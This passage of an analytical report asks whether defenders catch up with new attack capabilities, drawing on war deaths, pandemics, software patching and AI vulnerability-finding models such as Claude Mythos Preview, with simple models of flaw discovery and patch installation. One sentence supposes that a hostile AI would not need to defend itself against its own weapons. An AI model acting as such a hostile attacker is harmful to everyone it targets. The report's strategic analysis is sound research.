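# Do Defenders Keep Pace When Attackers Move First? Evidence from War, Disease, Software and AI

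## What does it mean for defenders to keep pace?

Attack and defense tend to develop in response to each other. An army fields a new weapon, and its enemy learns to counter it. A virus spreads, and laboratories make a vaccine. Someone finds a flaw in a program, and the developer releases a fix. A countermeasure is anything that makes an attack less effective, whether a tactic, a device, a vaccine or a software fix. Many people conclude from such examples that every dangerous capability eventually meets a matching defense.

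The lesson has found a new use in arguments about AI. In April 2026 Anthropic, an AI company, gave about 50 organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software and building attacks on them. The idea was that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything comparable. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a commentary on the limited release, predicted that defenders would gain the upper hand in the long term, though advanced attackers might pick up the new tools before defenders got around to them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the program, likewise expected far more secure software in the end and new risks on the way there. Both are cheerful about the end and uneasy about the middle. How much comfort the end should give depends on what can happen in the middle, and the general lesson is too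 loose to settle that. It can mean at least three things, each a bolder claim than the one above it:

1. A defense always comes eventually.
2. A defense comes before the loss is irreversible.
3. A defense comes before serious harm.

Suppose an island of 10,000 people lives on a single variety of potato and keeps a year's food in store. A new blight kills the crop. Plant breeders on the mainland start work at once, and after six years they have a potato that is fully resistant to the blight. By then the islanders have all starved or left for good. Someone who only collects examples of successful defenses could still count this one, even though it came long after serious harm and after the loss had become irreversible.

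Suppose instead that a neighbor can ship in enough grain to keep the islanders alive on short rations for eight years. The blight is the same and the breeders still take six years. Hunger does serious harm, but the island survives. Both stories have the same *lag*, the time from the first harmful use of an attack (here, the first ruined harvest) until a countermeasure is in wide use. They differ in the *survivable lag*, the longest lag a defender can bear before the loss becomes irreversible. This depends partly on how fast the harm grows and how much the defender can lose and still recover.

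This report uses "irreversible" to describe harm to the defender as a whole, such as when a state loses its independence or a population cannot recover. It doesn't apply the word to individual deaths, since every death is irreversible for the person who dies.

The word "eventually" poses a different problem, because it sets no deadline. During the Cold War, the United States tried to build a shield against nuclear missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper on AI and national security, counts it as a failure because an impermeable defense proved unfeasible despite heavy investment. Someone who believes defenders eventually catch up can still answer "not yet". No case could refute that belief, so it is of little use to someone deciding how worried to be.

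### Where the time goes

A lag has four stages: someone has to notice the attack, work out how it operates, make a countermeasure, and get that countermeasure to everyone who needs it. The stages don't always come in that order. Port cities quarantined ships, a crude countermeasure, long before anyone knew what a microbe was. The lag starts at the first harmful use, whether or not anybody notices, so if an intruder reads a company's mail for a year before an engineer spots the intrusion, that year is part of the lag.

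The last stage, delivering the countermeasure, is often the longest. It is also the easiest to forget, because the invention makes a better story. The *attacker's lead*, the period in which no defender can counter the attack at all, ends when the breeders produce the first resistant potato. The lag continues until the fields are full of the new potato.

Anthropic's program shows unusually clearly how work piles up after flaws are discovered. The defenders had a *head start*, since they looked for flaws before they knew of any attack, but much of the later work is the same either way. By late May 2026, Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. The model flagged 6,202 flaws that it rated serious. Human reviewers had checked 1,752 and found that 1,587 were real. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the software's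 maintainers, who had issued a *patch*, a change that removes the flaw, for 75.

Some of that shortfall arose because the customary 90 days for fixing a flaw before publication had barely begun, and some patches probably went uncounted because their makers did not announce them. But several maintainers also said they were short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Five months into the program, the security firm VulnCheck counted 202 fixes, or 0.8% of all findings, and calculated that only 9.8% of findings had reached a maintainer. The 0.8% is not comparable with 75 out of 530, which covers only serious flaws that Anthropic had already reported, but 202 fixes is still very few for five months.

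Companies repairing their own code did much better, even though they used a less capable model. Anthropic reported that customers of its code-scanning product patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It attributed this to companies being able to change their own code directly, whereas open-source fixes usually wait on volunteers and a coordinated disclosure process.

All of these figures cover the creation of patches but not their installation, and a patch protects only the machines that have it. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, software in critical infrastructure sometimes stays unpatched for years or even decades.

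### The offense-defense balance

People who argue about whether defenders will cope usually use a different idea, the *offense-defense balance*, which compares what an attacker must spend to reach a goal with what the defender must spend to prevent it. If the attack costs three dollars for every dollar of defense, the ratio is 3:1 and the defender has the advantage, while at 1:2 the attacker has it.

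The idea comes from the study of war. Van Evera, in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998), names a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis as the classic work. Jervis asked whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar on defense to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces that could attack. He also asked a separate question, whether a state with a given set of forces does better to strike first or to absorb the other side's attack. Van Evera offered two measures of the balance between offense and defense: the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a target with comparable resources, or the resource advantage the aggressor needs for a given chance of success. Van Evera adds that conquest is almost never easier than defense in absolute terms, so "offense dominant" in the article means only that attack is easier than usual.

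Later writers have used the term more broadly. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists versions based on spending, the extent of damage, vulnerability to coercion, and difficulty or inconvenience. Two people who disagree about "the balance" in computer security may therefore simply be measuring different things. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which deals with organizations that are slow to update their defenses, stays close to the original meaning and compares how much each side must invest to win. The cost ratio is the most useful version here because it is specific enough that we can learn from the cases where it fails.

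Take three invented countries, the Plains, the Mountains and the Coast. They all have the same kinds of tanks, rifles and aircraft.

| Attacker | Defender | Goal | Attacker's cost : defender's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plains | Mountains | Half the territory | 3:1 |
| Plains | Mountains | All the territory | 1:1 |
| Plains | Coast | Half the territory | 1:2 |
| Mountains | Plains | Half the territory | 1:6 |

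The Mountains can hold a few passes cheaply, which is why the ratio is 3:1. Their population is too small to hold every valley without being spread thin, so an invader who wants the whole country faces a much better ratio than one who wants half. The Coast has long beaches and no passes. The Plains are open ground, and the Mountains have put most of their military budget into attack. The technology is the same in every row, so we can't say whether tanks favor offense without specifying who is attacking whom, and for what.

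When either side might start the war, the ratios for both directions of attack matter. Multiplying the two ratios for half the territory, 3:1 and 1:6, gives 1:2, so the overall balance between these rivals favors attack even though one of them is hard to invade. Improving one ratio can also worsen another. Suppose the Plains build walls that stop both armies and travelers, and the Coast has a contagious weapon it has never used because it feared the disease would spread back across the border. The walls would help defend the Plains against the Mountains, but they would also remove the Coast's reason for not using the weapon, since infected travelers could no longer bring the disease back.

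General verdicts about a whole field deserve some suspicion for this reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity, and that AI may increase that advantage. That may well be right for many pairings. But a lone attacker who wants to sicken a city and a government that wants to disable an army have different budgets and face different defenses, so one verdict cannot cover both. *Superintelligence Strategy* sorts technologies themselves, recommending that defense-dominant ones spread widely and catastrophic offense-dominant ones do not, but its own examples don't fit this sorting well. The same AI tool for finding flaws is much less of a threat to a browser like Chrome, which gets frequent updates, than to infrastructure running old software.

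A cost ratio compares two totals, so it leaves out time even when the attacker, defender and goal are all specified. If the Mountains can stop an invasion for a third of what the invasion costs, but need five years to turn the money into fortifications, the 3:1 ratio doesn't help them against an army that arrives next month. Extra money can't always shorten the delay, since a vaccine trial has to run long enough to show who falls ill and who does not. Jervis noted that when wars are quick, even a large state with a strong economy cannot wait, because the war will be over before its products reach the army.

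The offense-defense balance affects how much a delay hurts. Van Evera argued that when conquest is easy, losses are less reversible, and a small one can lead to a state's demise. So a balance that favors the attacker probably shortens the delay a defender can survive. Researchers have to measure the actual delay separately.

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) treats speed as a separate variable. In its model, an intruder must get past several defenses before the defender detects the break-in. The defensive speed advantage is λτ, where λ is the rate of detection and τ is the typical time needed to get past one defense. A value below one means that the defender is too slow.

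A simplified calculation shows how much the speed of detection can matter. Suppose detection and bypass both happen at random, each at a constant rate, where λ is the rate of detection and τ is the average time needed to bypass a defense. The intruder then gets past one defense undetected with probability 1/(1 + λτ), and past *n* of them with probability 1/(1 + λτ)ⁿ. With ten defenses and λτ = 1, one attempt in 1,024 succeeds. If detection is half as fast and nothing else changes, about one in 58 succeeds, and the defender needs 17 defenses instead of ten to get back to roughly one in a thousand. A single break-in takes hours or days, whereas an army might need years to re-equip, but the calculation shows how much a defender can lose by being slow, even when its defenses are otherwise unchanged.

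### War, disease and software as evidence

Measuring real lags means going to the record, and there are three large ones. They differ most in what the defender is up against.

In war, once a defender finds an answer to a new weapon, the attacker looks for a way around it, and the defender may have to start again. Military history can therefore show how long organizations take to respond to people who are actively trying to stop them. The evidence is messy, though, because it is hard to tell what caused a recovery. Van Evera counts technology, doctrine, geography, social structure and alliances among the things that shape the balance between offense and defense, so a recovery that seems to come from a new device may owe more to an ally. The evidence is also biased toward survivors, because a country that falls in six weeks never fields its countermeasure and so drops out of any average of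 how long countermeasures took.

A natural virus adapts only by evolution. Copying errors produce variants, and the variants that spread best become common. They can make a vaccine less effective, sometimes much less, but nobody plans them or times them for when hospitals are full. Pandemics therefore show how long research, trials, manufacture and delivery take when the threat has no strategy. Because deaths are counted, researchers can also estimate the harm from each month's delay, which they can seldom do in war. The cost ratio hardly applies, since a virus has no budget. Past pandemics probably make defense against engineered diseases look easier than it would be, because a person who designs a pathogen can take existing vaccines into account. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects defenses against engineered pathogens to lag behind the threats for the more basic reason that cures are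 complex and slow to develop.

Attackers of software adapt on purpose, as soldiers do. But software defenders have an advantage that no army or health service has, because a program's maker can fix it once and copy the fix worldwide for almost nothing. Researchers also have dated records for thousands of software flaws, while military historians have them for only a few dozen weapons. Software best shows the last stage of the lag, because a fix needs almost no manufacture or transport and the remaining delay is mostly the time people take to install it on each machine. A hospital scanner that nobody updates is just as open to attack after the patch comes out.

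## Why do some people expect defense to catch up every time?

One way to judge whether defenders keep pace is to look at total losses rather than individual cases. If attackers had been pulling ahead, losses should have grown over the decades. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2023) looked for that growth in computer security, war and biology and did not find it.

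A dollar buys about ten million times as much computing as it did in the 1970s. Tabarrok imagines telling people back then that by 2020 any terrorist could carry more computing power than IBM had ever produced. They would probably have predicted a disaster. Yet viruses and ransomware still threaten only a small part of the online economy, and no country has gained a decisive advantage. The US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, or roughly fivefold overall. That is faster than the economy grew, but Tabarrok reckons the online part of the economy grew at a similar rate.

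Tabarrok uses a graph of war deaths per person from 1400 to 2013. The rate fluctuates widely but has almost no long-run trend, even though the period begins with swords and horses and ends with tanks and air strikes. No invention pushed the death rate far outside the range it had already covered by 1650. In biology, the cost of reading a human genome fell by a factor of about a million, but biological attacks did not become noticeably more common or more harmful.

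Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that the same people attack and defend. An invader has to hold what it conquers, and a hacker has to keep other hackers out. A technology that makes attacking easier therefore helps them attack but also makes them easier to attack, so it may leave the balance of power about where it was.

Tabarrok's later essay, *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance*, adds a second mechanism, taken from failed predictions about oil. In the early 2000s many writers expected scarce oil to bring economic collapse because they projected rising prices but forgot that buyers would switch to substitutes. Similarly, if $10,000 worth of drones can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, a navy will buy any protection that works and costs less than the ships it would otherwise lose. The more valuable the target, the more protection the navy can afford.

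Tabarrok allows that AI might be different, but puts the burden of proof on anyone who predicts a break with such a long pattern. That seems fair if the pattern is real. Attempts to forecast shifts in the offense-defense balance have often failed, according to War on the Rocks, a website about defense and foreign policy, so confident predictions of a break deserve some doubt even if the pattern isn't real.

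### What war deaths measure

The graph of war deaths is much weaker evidence of a stable balance. Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, points out that the balance differs from one pair of opponents to the next, so a worldwide death rate is at best loosely related to it. An advantage for either side could also raise the death rate, because the theory predicts more wars when conquest is easy and longer wars, which can kill more people, when defense is easy. Machine guns and barbed wire helped defenders in the First World War, which is one of the peaks on the graph.

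Specialists also disagree about how the balance between attack and defense relates to war. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) argues that the history of changes in military technology and organization suggests the reverse of the conventional view, which is that an advantage for attackers brings more war. A 2021 article from NDU Press, the publisher of the US National Defense University, describes the balance as constantly shifting, and not only because of technology. Ben Stewart, who commented on Tabarrok's essay, listed some familiar shifts, all of which are compatible with a flat death rate: castles favored defenders until cannons could knock them down, and tanks later helped attackers.

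The death toll also mixes too many causes. According to Our World in Data's *Global death rate in violent political conflicts over the long run* (2023), the series is meant to include civilians as well as soldiers, and deaths from disease and starvation as well as from fighting. Deadlier weapons and better medicine could therefore cancel out and leave the death rate flat.

The data also have gaps, especially for the distant past and outside Europe. They come from a catalog by the political scientist Peter Brecke, who called it unfinished and thought it could easily grow by 20% or more. Where Brecke found no estimate of a conflict's deaths, Our World in Data enters 32, the minimum for inclusion. If the early figures are too low, the apparent lack of a trend may hide a decline, which would support Tabarrok's conclusion but not his claim of stability.

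O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land, whereas the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago surely controlled less than 1%. By that measure conquerors have done fairly well, but it is also a crude measure, since states grow partly by learning to govern larger areas.

The graph's logarithmic scale makes the record look calmer than it was, because equal distances on it stand for equal multiples, so a rise from 2 deaths to 20 looks the same as a rise from 20 to 200. Business Insider's *This insane chart shows how violence has spiked* gives approximate values from a graph of the same catalog. It puts the rate at 2 deaths per 100,000 people in both 1400 and 2000, but at 150 in the Thirty Years' War, 90 in the First World War and 200 in the Second. A record with no trend can include both a rate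 of 2 per 100,000, which in a world of eight billion people means 160,000 deaths a year, and a rate of 200, which means 16 million.

Swings this large also make it very hard to tell whether the underlying danger has changed. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Their sizes are heavy-tailed, meaning that most wars are fairly small but a few are so large that they dominate any average. Large wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began every 6.2 years on average before 1940 and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. When Clauset simulated histories in which the underlying risk never changed, 62% of them contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as this one. The postwar pattern would have to continue for about another century to be statistically significant.

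O'Keefe had argued that the worst wars were growing deadlier. Vasco Grilo replied that since the 15th century, the peak death rate had risen from one century to the next three times and fallen twice, and that a slight upward tendency in heavy-tailed data proves little. O'Keefe answered that he had moved significantly toward Grilo's position. But the same objection weakens Tabarrok's argument, because data this erratic can't show that the danger stayed the same either.

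The danger could be large even if it is stable. In Clauset's model, which assumes that nothing changes over time, the chance of at least one war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War is 43% per century. Clauset also warns against dividing deaths by world population, which amounts to assuming that a war in Yemen becomes more violent when Canada's population grows. World population has grown more than tenfold since 1400, so a flat death rate per person means more than ten times as many deaths.

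### What people leave exposed

The evidence from computer security has a different weakness, because people choose what to put within an attacker's reach. A bank would not offer online banking if it expected thieves to empty its customers' accounts every week. Low losses may therefore mean that defenses are good, or that people have kept their valuables out of attackers' reach.

Tabarrok's measure could miss a huge change, as encryption shows. A couple of centuries ago, a single expert had a decent chance of breaking a government's codes. In the Second World War, reading the messages of Germany's Enigma machine took teams of exceptional mathematicians. Now anyone can download encryption that intruders usually find easier to bypass than to break. This was a large gain for defenders, and online shopping depends on it. Without it, the internet economy would have been small, but losses might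 still have been a small share of it.

*Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) has better figures, comparing that year with 2012. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value but had fallen slightly as a share of all payments, and many other patterns were fairly stable. These trends support Tabarrok, but losses are only part of the cost. Entirely new kinds of computer crime cost a typical citizen only tens of cents a year and payment fraud cost tens of dollars, while defending against the systems behind both cost tens of dollars more. People who are never attacked therefore bear much of the burden. If attackers got better and defenders doubled their spending in response, losses could stay level even though the balance had shifted against defenders.

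Tabarrok's second mechanism predicts roughly this. It makes steady losses more likely, but it also makes them poor evidence of a steady balance between attack and defense. The record is also incomplete because governments keep many of their own cyber operations secret.

People can reduce their exposure to computer attacks by disconnecting a machine or keeping a paper copy. They can't reduce their exposure to disease nearly as much, because everyone has to breathe. So even if defenders had always caught up in computer security, we could infer little from that about engineered viruses.

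The evidence from gene sequencing is the weakest of the three. Reading a genome is different from making a pathogen, and it helps defenders identify outbreaks and design vaccines. Most of the fall in price also happened while sequencing was still far too expensive for a small group. A group that can afford only a thousandth of the price still can't buy after the price falls by 90%.

An attack may also never have happened because no one able to carry it out wanted to. The commenter gwern gave the example of multi-gigaton nuclear bombs, which are widely considered feasible but have never been built by any state. Normal governments have no use for a weapon that would set a continent on fire, and fewer than ten could ever have considered building one. Their restraint is weak evidence of what would happen if thousands of people had the choice.

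### When a temporary advantage is enough

The idea that every attacker must also defend fits states fairly well but fits some other attackers badly. The commenter Wei Dai pointed out that a person who wants to destroy the world with a bioweapon has nothing to defend. Another commenter, David Manheim, concluded that if Tabarrok's explanation of why past balances were stable is correct, we should worry more about bioweapons, because the explanation doesn't cover them. Rapid-firing guns and explosives have already sharply increased the number of people one violent individual can kill, whatever happened to the balance between armies. O'Keefe adds that a hostile AI might not need to defend itself against its own weapons either.

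O'Keefe's main reply, which doesn't depend on any trend, is that even attackers who have something to defend may not have to defend it until later. An attacker needs an advantage that is large enough and lasts long enough to destroy or conquer one particular victim. It doesn't help that victim if everyone else then copies the weapon and the balance returns to normal.

A hypothetical continent has ten equal states. Once a century, one of them invents a weapon that nobody else can counter and uses it to conquer a neighbor. Within ten years all the surviving states have the weapon and a defense against it, and the continent is at peace for the next 90 years. After nine centuries only one state is left. Yet a historian who averaged over the whole period would find a fairly stable balance between attack and defense, because it was even 90% of the time and recovered after every shock.

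O'Keefe notes that a short-lived advantage can encourage an attack. A state that expects its lead to last has time to bargain or wait, but one that expects rivals to catch up next year has a reason to strike now. The belief that defenders always catch up could therefore increase the danger in the period before they do.

Tabarrok's account of defensive spending, like a cost ratio, leaves out time, but the navy's protection has to exist before the drones arrive. In one of Tabarrok's examples, accurate rifles made it easier to assassinate an American president, and guards responded with armored cars and bulletproof glass. But such rifles had been cheap and common for decades when a gunman used one to kill John F. Kennedy in an open car in 1963. The Secret Service then had the car rebuilt with armor and a fixed roof.

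*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* presents simple models in which growing investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders only later. The commenter finm tentatively described a separate problem with speed. If attack and defense both get faster by the same factor, neither side gains, but some steps in defense may run at a fixed speed, for instance because a person has to approve them. A defender who always takes a week to respond is fast enough against an attack that needs a year to do serious harm, but too slow against one that needs a day.

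### Disasters that nobody could record

Tabarrok's data could never include a failure of defense that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. When an army destroys a state, its neighbors can still write down what happened. Anyone who looks back will find that humanity has survived so far, however dangerous the past was. This is an observer selection effect, meaning that the evidence is limited to what someone could be around to see.

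In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that this makes the past look safer than it was. Their examples are mostly natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcano eruptions. In their simplest model, they assume a 50% chance of an eruption in a given period and a 10% chance that life survives it.

Picture 1,000 planets with those odds. Call them violent, and compare them with 1,000 calm planets where the chance of an eruption is only 0.1 but eruptions are just as deadly. After one period, the average result is this:

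| Outcome | Violent planets | Calm planets |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 500 | 900 |
| Eruption, life survives | 50 | 10 |
| Eruption, life ends | 450 | 90 |

Life continues on 550 of the violent planets, and on 50 of those the inhabitants can find traces of an eruption. Survivors who relied on these traces would put the chance of an eruption at one in 11 when it was really one in two, understating the danger by a factor of 5.5. When every eruption is fatal, survivors never find traces of one, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that historical estimates then deserve no confidence at all. If the same holds for weapons, we could infer almost nothing about the likelihood of a total failure of defense from six centuries without one.

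Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The factor of 5.5 describes what survivors should expect to find if they already know that their planet is violent. Real survivors instead know what they found and want to work out whether their planet is violent.

Of the inhabited planets with no eruption in their past, 500 are violent and 900 are calm, so the odds are 9 to 5 that such a planet is calm. A visitor from a completely safe world, whose existence never depended on the outcome, would get the same odds from the same record. Thomas makes this point with a Martian called Jill, who studies the Earth's eruptions and has every reason to trust what she finds. An Earthling who knows the same facts should reach the same conclusion.

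The same is true of planets with a past eruption. Eruptions struck 500 violent planets and 100 calm ones, a ratio of 5 to 1. Survivors remain on 50 violent planets and 10 calm ones, the same ratio. Everyone died on 90% of the planets in each group, so the deaths do not distort the comparison.

After ten periods, about one of the 1,000 violent planets will have a clean record, compared with about 349 of the calm ones. Someone who looks back on ten quiet periods can therefore be more than 99% confident that the planet is calm. Thomas objects that the earlier argument neglects the fact that long survival is evidence that fatal events are rare. This evidence cancels the distortion that Ćirković and colleagues describe.

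Selection can still mislead in more ordinary ways. Thomas imagines a researcher who seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has died of a heart attack, but that isn't evidence about the diet, since the researcher would have found such people whether or not it helped. It would be impressive if the researcher had picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100. Someone who asks whether a new weapon ever wiped out any of today's states makes the same mistake, because they have all survived. Following every state that existed in some earlier year avoids this problem.

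The anthropic shadow holds only under unusual assumptions. Trammell and Lukas Finnveden worked through them in the comments on Eli Rose's 2024 forum post about Thomas's paper, also titled *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. Suppose all planets in the universe are of the same kind, but nobody knows which. Suppose also that you take it for granted that you would be among the survivors living at this stage of history, and ask only which survivor you are. In a violent universe, 500 of the 550 surviving planets have a clean record, or 91%. In a calm one, 900 of 910 do, or 99%. A clean record is nearly as likely in either universe, so it tells you very little about which one you live in.

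Finnveden called this choice of comparison group kind of wild, and Trammell knew of nobody who had argued for it. Philosophers still disagree about how people should reason from their own existence, so the question isn't fully settled, but the case for treating survival as ordinary evidence is much stronger.

### What the long record establishes

The length of a disaster-free record matters much more than whether anyone would have survived a disaster to record it. Trammell compares a disaster that has never happened with rain in a place where it has never rained. The past frequency of zero is probably too low an estimate of the chance of rain, whether or not rain would have killed the observer. The estimate should fall toward zero as the dry spell gets longer.

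Our species has survived natural dangers for 200,000 years. Thomas cites a calculation that surviving this long would be about a million times more likely if the yearly risk of extinction were one in 100 million than if it were seven in 100,000, so our survival strongly favors the lower estimate.

The track record for new weapons is short. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the risk of nuclear war had been 3.6% every year, there would still have been about a 5% chance of reaching 2026 without one. The same yearly risk would make a nuclear war in the next century about 97% likely. The 81 years without nuclear war are real evidence against a risk that high, but they can't show that the risk is tiny. A capability that appears next year will start with no track record.

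Extrapolating from older wars doesn't supply the missing evidence. Grilo used combatant deaths since 1816 to estimate that the yearly chance of a war causing human extinction is about six in 100 trillion, but warned that the figure could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Nearly all of those wars were fought with weapons that could not have killed everyone, even if defense had failed completely.

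Tabarrok's evidence shows that harm doesn't rise in proportion as tools become cheaper or more powerful. A forecast of losses based only on the price of computing would have been too high by a factor of thousands or more. People adapt and spend more on protection, and most never want to attack anyone, so forecasts that leave this out will usually be too pessimistic.

Humanity has also survived every war since 1400, with deaths peaking at about one person in 500 per year. This is consistent with defenses arriving after serious harm but before the loss became irreversible for humanity. It does not imply that any single state or people will be defended in time. The record also can't be used to determine how long defenders took, because the line on the graph falls whether a war ends because someone found a countermeasure or because one side was destroyed.

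## Does more effort on both sides end up favoring defenders?

There is also a theoretical reason to expect defenders to catch up with a new capability, though history can't establish that they will. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe ask what happens when an attacker and a defender both invest more. The natural guess is that proportional increases cancel out, as a fixed cost ratio implies. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat $1 million of defense, for example, it should need $6 million to beat $2 million.

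Defensive effort often achieves little until there is enough of it to close the gaps. A wall along half a border stops hardly any invaders because they can go around it, but a wall twice as long can close the border. Garfinkel and Dafoe use this reasoning to derive the pattern mentioned earlier, in which more effort on both sides favors attackers at first and defenders later.

Garfinkel and Dafoe use a *contest success function*, which takes what each side invests and gives the result the attacker can expect, such as the chance of victory or the amount of territory captured. They look at how this result changes when both investments grow together.

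### Invading across a border

In their model of a ground invasion, the attacker can strike at several points along a front, and the outcome is measured by how many of its soldiers get through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker chooses a few points and sends as many soldiers to each as will fit. Attacking is also harder than holding ground, so the attacker loses more than one soldier for each defender it faces.

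Suppose the front has ten points with room for 10,000 attackers at each, and every defender costs the attacker two soldiers. The two armies are always the same size:

| Size of each army | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Attackers who get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 8,000 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 12,000 |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 12,000 |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 8,000 |
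| 50,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 0 |

As both armies grow, the attacker can at first break through in more places. But each place also gets harder to break through, and with 50,000 soldiers on each side the attacker can't break through anywhere. These numbers depend on strong simplifications, such as assuming that there are no reinforcements and that every point is the same. A much more detailed model from 1991, with several dozen variables, shows the same rise and fall.

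Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the mechanism with the Normandy landings of 1944. Allied deception led the German army to spread its troops across many possible landing sites, so the Allies could outnumber it where they landed. The Allies were also close to the limit of how many troops they could usefully land, and Sword Beach in particular was congested. With far larger forces on both sides, Germany could have defended every plausible site more comfortably, although this can't be tested.

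### Searching for the same flaws

The second model replaces points on a front with flaws in a program. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker can use, and it is a *zero-day* until a patch exists. Both sides search the same software, and the attacker can use any flaw it has found but the defender has not.

Suppose there are 100 flaws, and each side finds each flaw with probability *p*, independently of the other side. The attacker finds 100·p flaws on average. The defender misses a fraction 1 − p of them, so the attacker has 100·p·(1 − p) usable flaws.

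When both sides search little (*p* = 0.1), the attacker finds ten flaws and the defender has found one of them, which leaves nine usable. The number of usable flaws peaks at 25, when each side finds half of all flaws. It falls back to nine at *p* = 0.9 and to about one at *p* = 0.99.

That last figure is less reassuring than it looks, because one flaw can be enough. At *p* = 0.99, the attacker still has a 63% chance of having at least one usable flaw, and *p* has to reach about 0.999 before that chance drops below 10%. But some attacks need several flaws at once. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four zero-days.

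Nobody knows how many flaws a large program contains, so *p* can't be measured directly. But the overlap between separate searches gives a clue, since two searchers who have each found nearly all the flaws will have found mostly the same ones. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, describes a test in which the security vendor Echo had three AI models search three open-source projects. Of the 121 potential flaws that remained after Echo removed duplicates and false alarms, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

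These numbers are almost exactly what we would expect if each model had independently found a sixth of about 290 flaws. That would put *p* at roughly 0.17, where more effort on both sides still helps attackers. This is a rough estimate from a single test, and a longer search would presumably have found more flaws. The true *p* could also be lower, because a flaw that is easy for one model to find is probably easy for the others, which makes the overlap larger than chance alone would.

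If attackers and defenders use similar tools, they will find more of the same flaws, which helps defenders. Suppose each side finds 50 of the 100 flaws. If the defender has found 40 of the attacker's 50, instead of the 25 expected by chance, the attacker can use only the remaining ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated tools might have this effect. Echo's test shows little sign of this overlap so far, at least between different models.

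### Defenses that can't cover everything

Both curves turn down because the number of openings is limited and the defender can eventually cover them all. Missile defense probably has no such limit. If a warship fires two interceptors at every incoming missile and each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting, about 9% of the missiles get past both. That is roughly one missile in an attack of ten but 90 in an attack of 1,000, even though the ship fires 100 times as many interceptors in the larger attack.

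To do better, the ship would have to fill the air with interceptors so densely that nothing could get through, and they would start to hit each other. Garfinkel and Dafoe think swarms of defensive drones might come closer to blocking everything, because drones can hover and coordinate. They left attacks with pathogens for future work, so their result doesn't directly support optimism about engineered diseases.

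### Patches that people don't install

In the software model, a flaw stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it, as if every machine got the patch at once. This report therefore extends the model with one more number, *c*, the share of machines that install each patch. The chance that the defender has found a given flaw and a typical machine has the patch is c·p. Such a machine therefore has 100·p·(1 − c·p) usable flaws:

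| Share of flaws each side finds (*p*) | Everyone installs (*c* = 1) | 90% install | 60% install | 40% install |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 28 | 35 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 17 | 41 | 58 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 11 | 40 | 60 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 60 |

With 60% installation, a typical machine has about 41 usable flaws at *p* = 0.9 and still has 40 when both sides find everything, because finding a flaw doesn't protect machines that don't install the fix. If half of all machines or fewer install patches, every increase in effort on both sides helps attackers.

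These averages also hide large differences between machines. If the same 40% of machines never update, at *p* = 1 the other 60% are safe from all 100 flaws, while the 40% are exposed to all of them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* similarly objects that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is relevant only if defenders invest. Many organizations don't. In a UK government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

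Patches can even help attackers. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a forum post that expects AI to favor defense in the long run, says that publishing a patch reveals the flaw or lets attackers work it out. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* says that organizations using the software may have to update thousands or even millions of systems. If attackers learn of every flaw that defenders patch, the number of usable flaws on a typical machine rises from 35 to 45, assuming *p* = 0.5 and 60% installation.

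Lohn and Jackson's *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) studied the race that begins once a flaw is public. Attackers write an *exploit*, a working way to use the flaw, while defenders write a patch and get people to install it. In the model, installing the patch takes much longer than writing it. CSET's one-page summary, which has the same title, therefore reports that if exploits and patches both took no time to write, 30% more systems would be exposed on day 100 than are exposed on that day now. Faster installation would help far more than faster patch writing.

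### A supply of flaws that doesn't run out

The downturn also requires a finite number of flaws that the defender can realistically find and fix. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that this is true of its browser, Firefox. Mozilla's engineers had just fixed 271 flaws found by an AI model, and an elite human researcher could have found each of them. Mozilla reasons that people designed the browser in parts they could understand, so its flaws should be understandable too.

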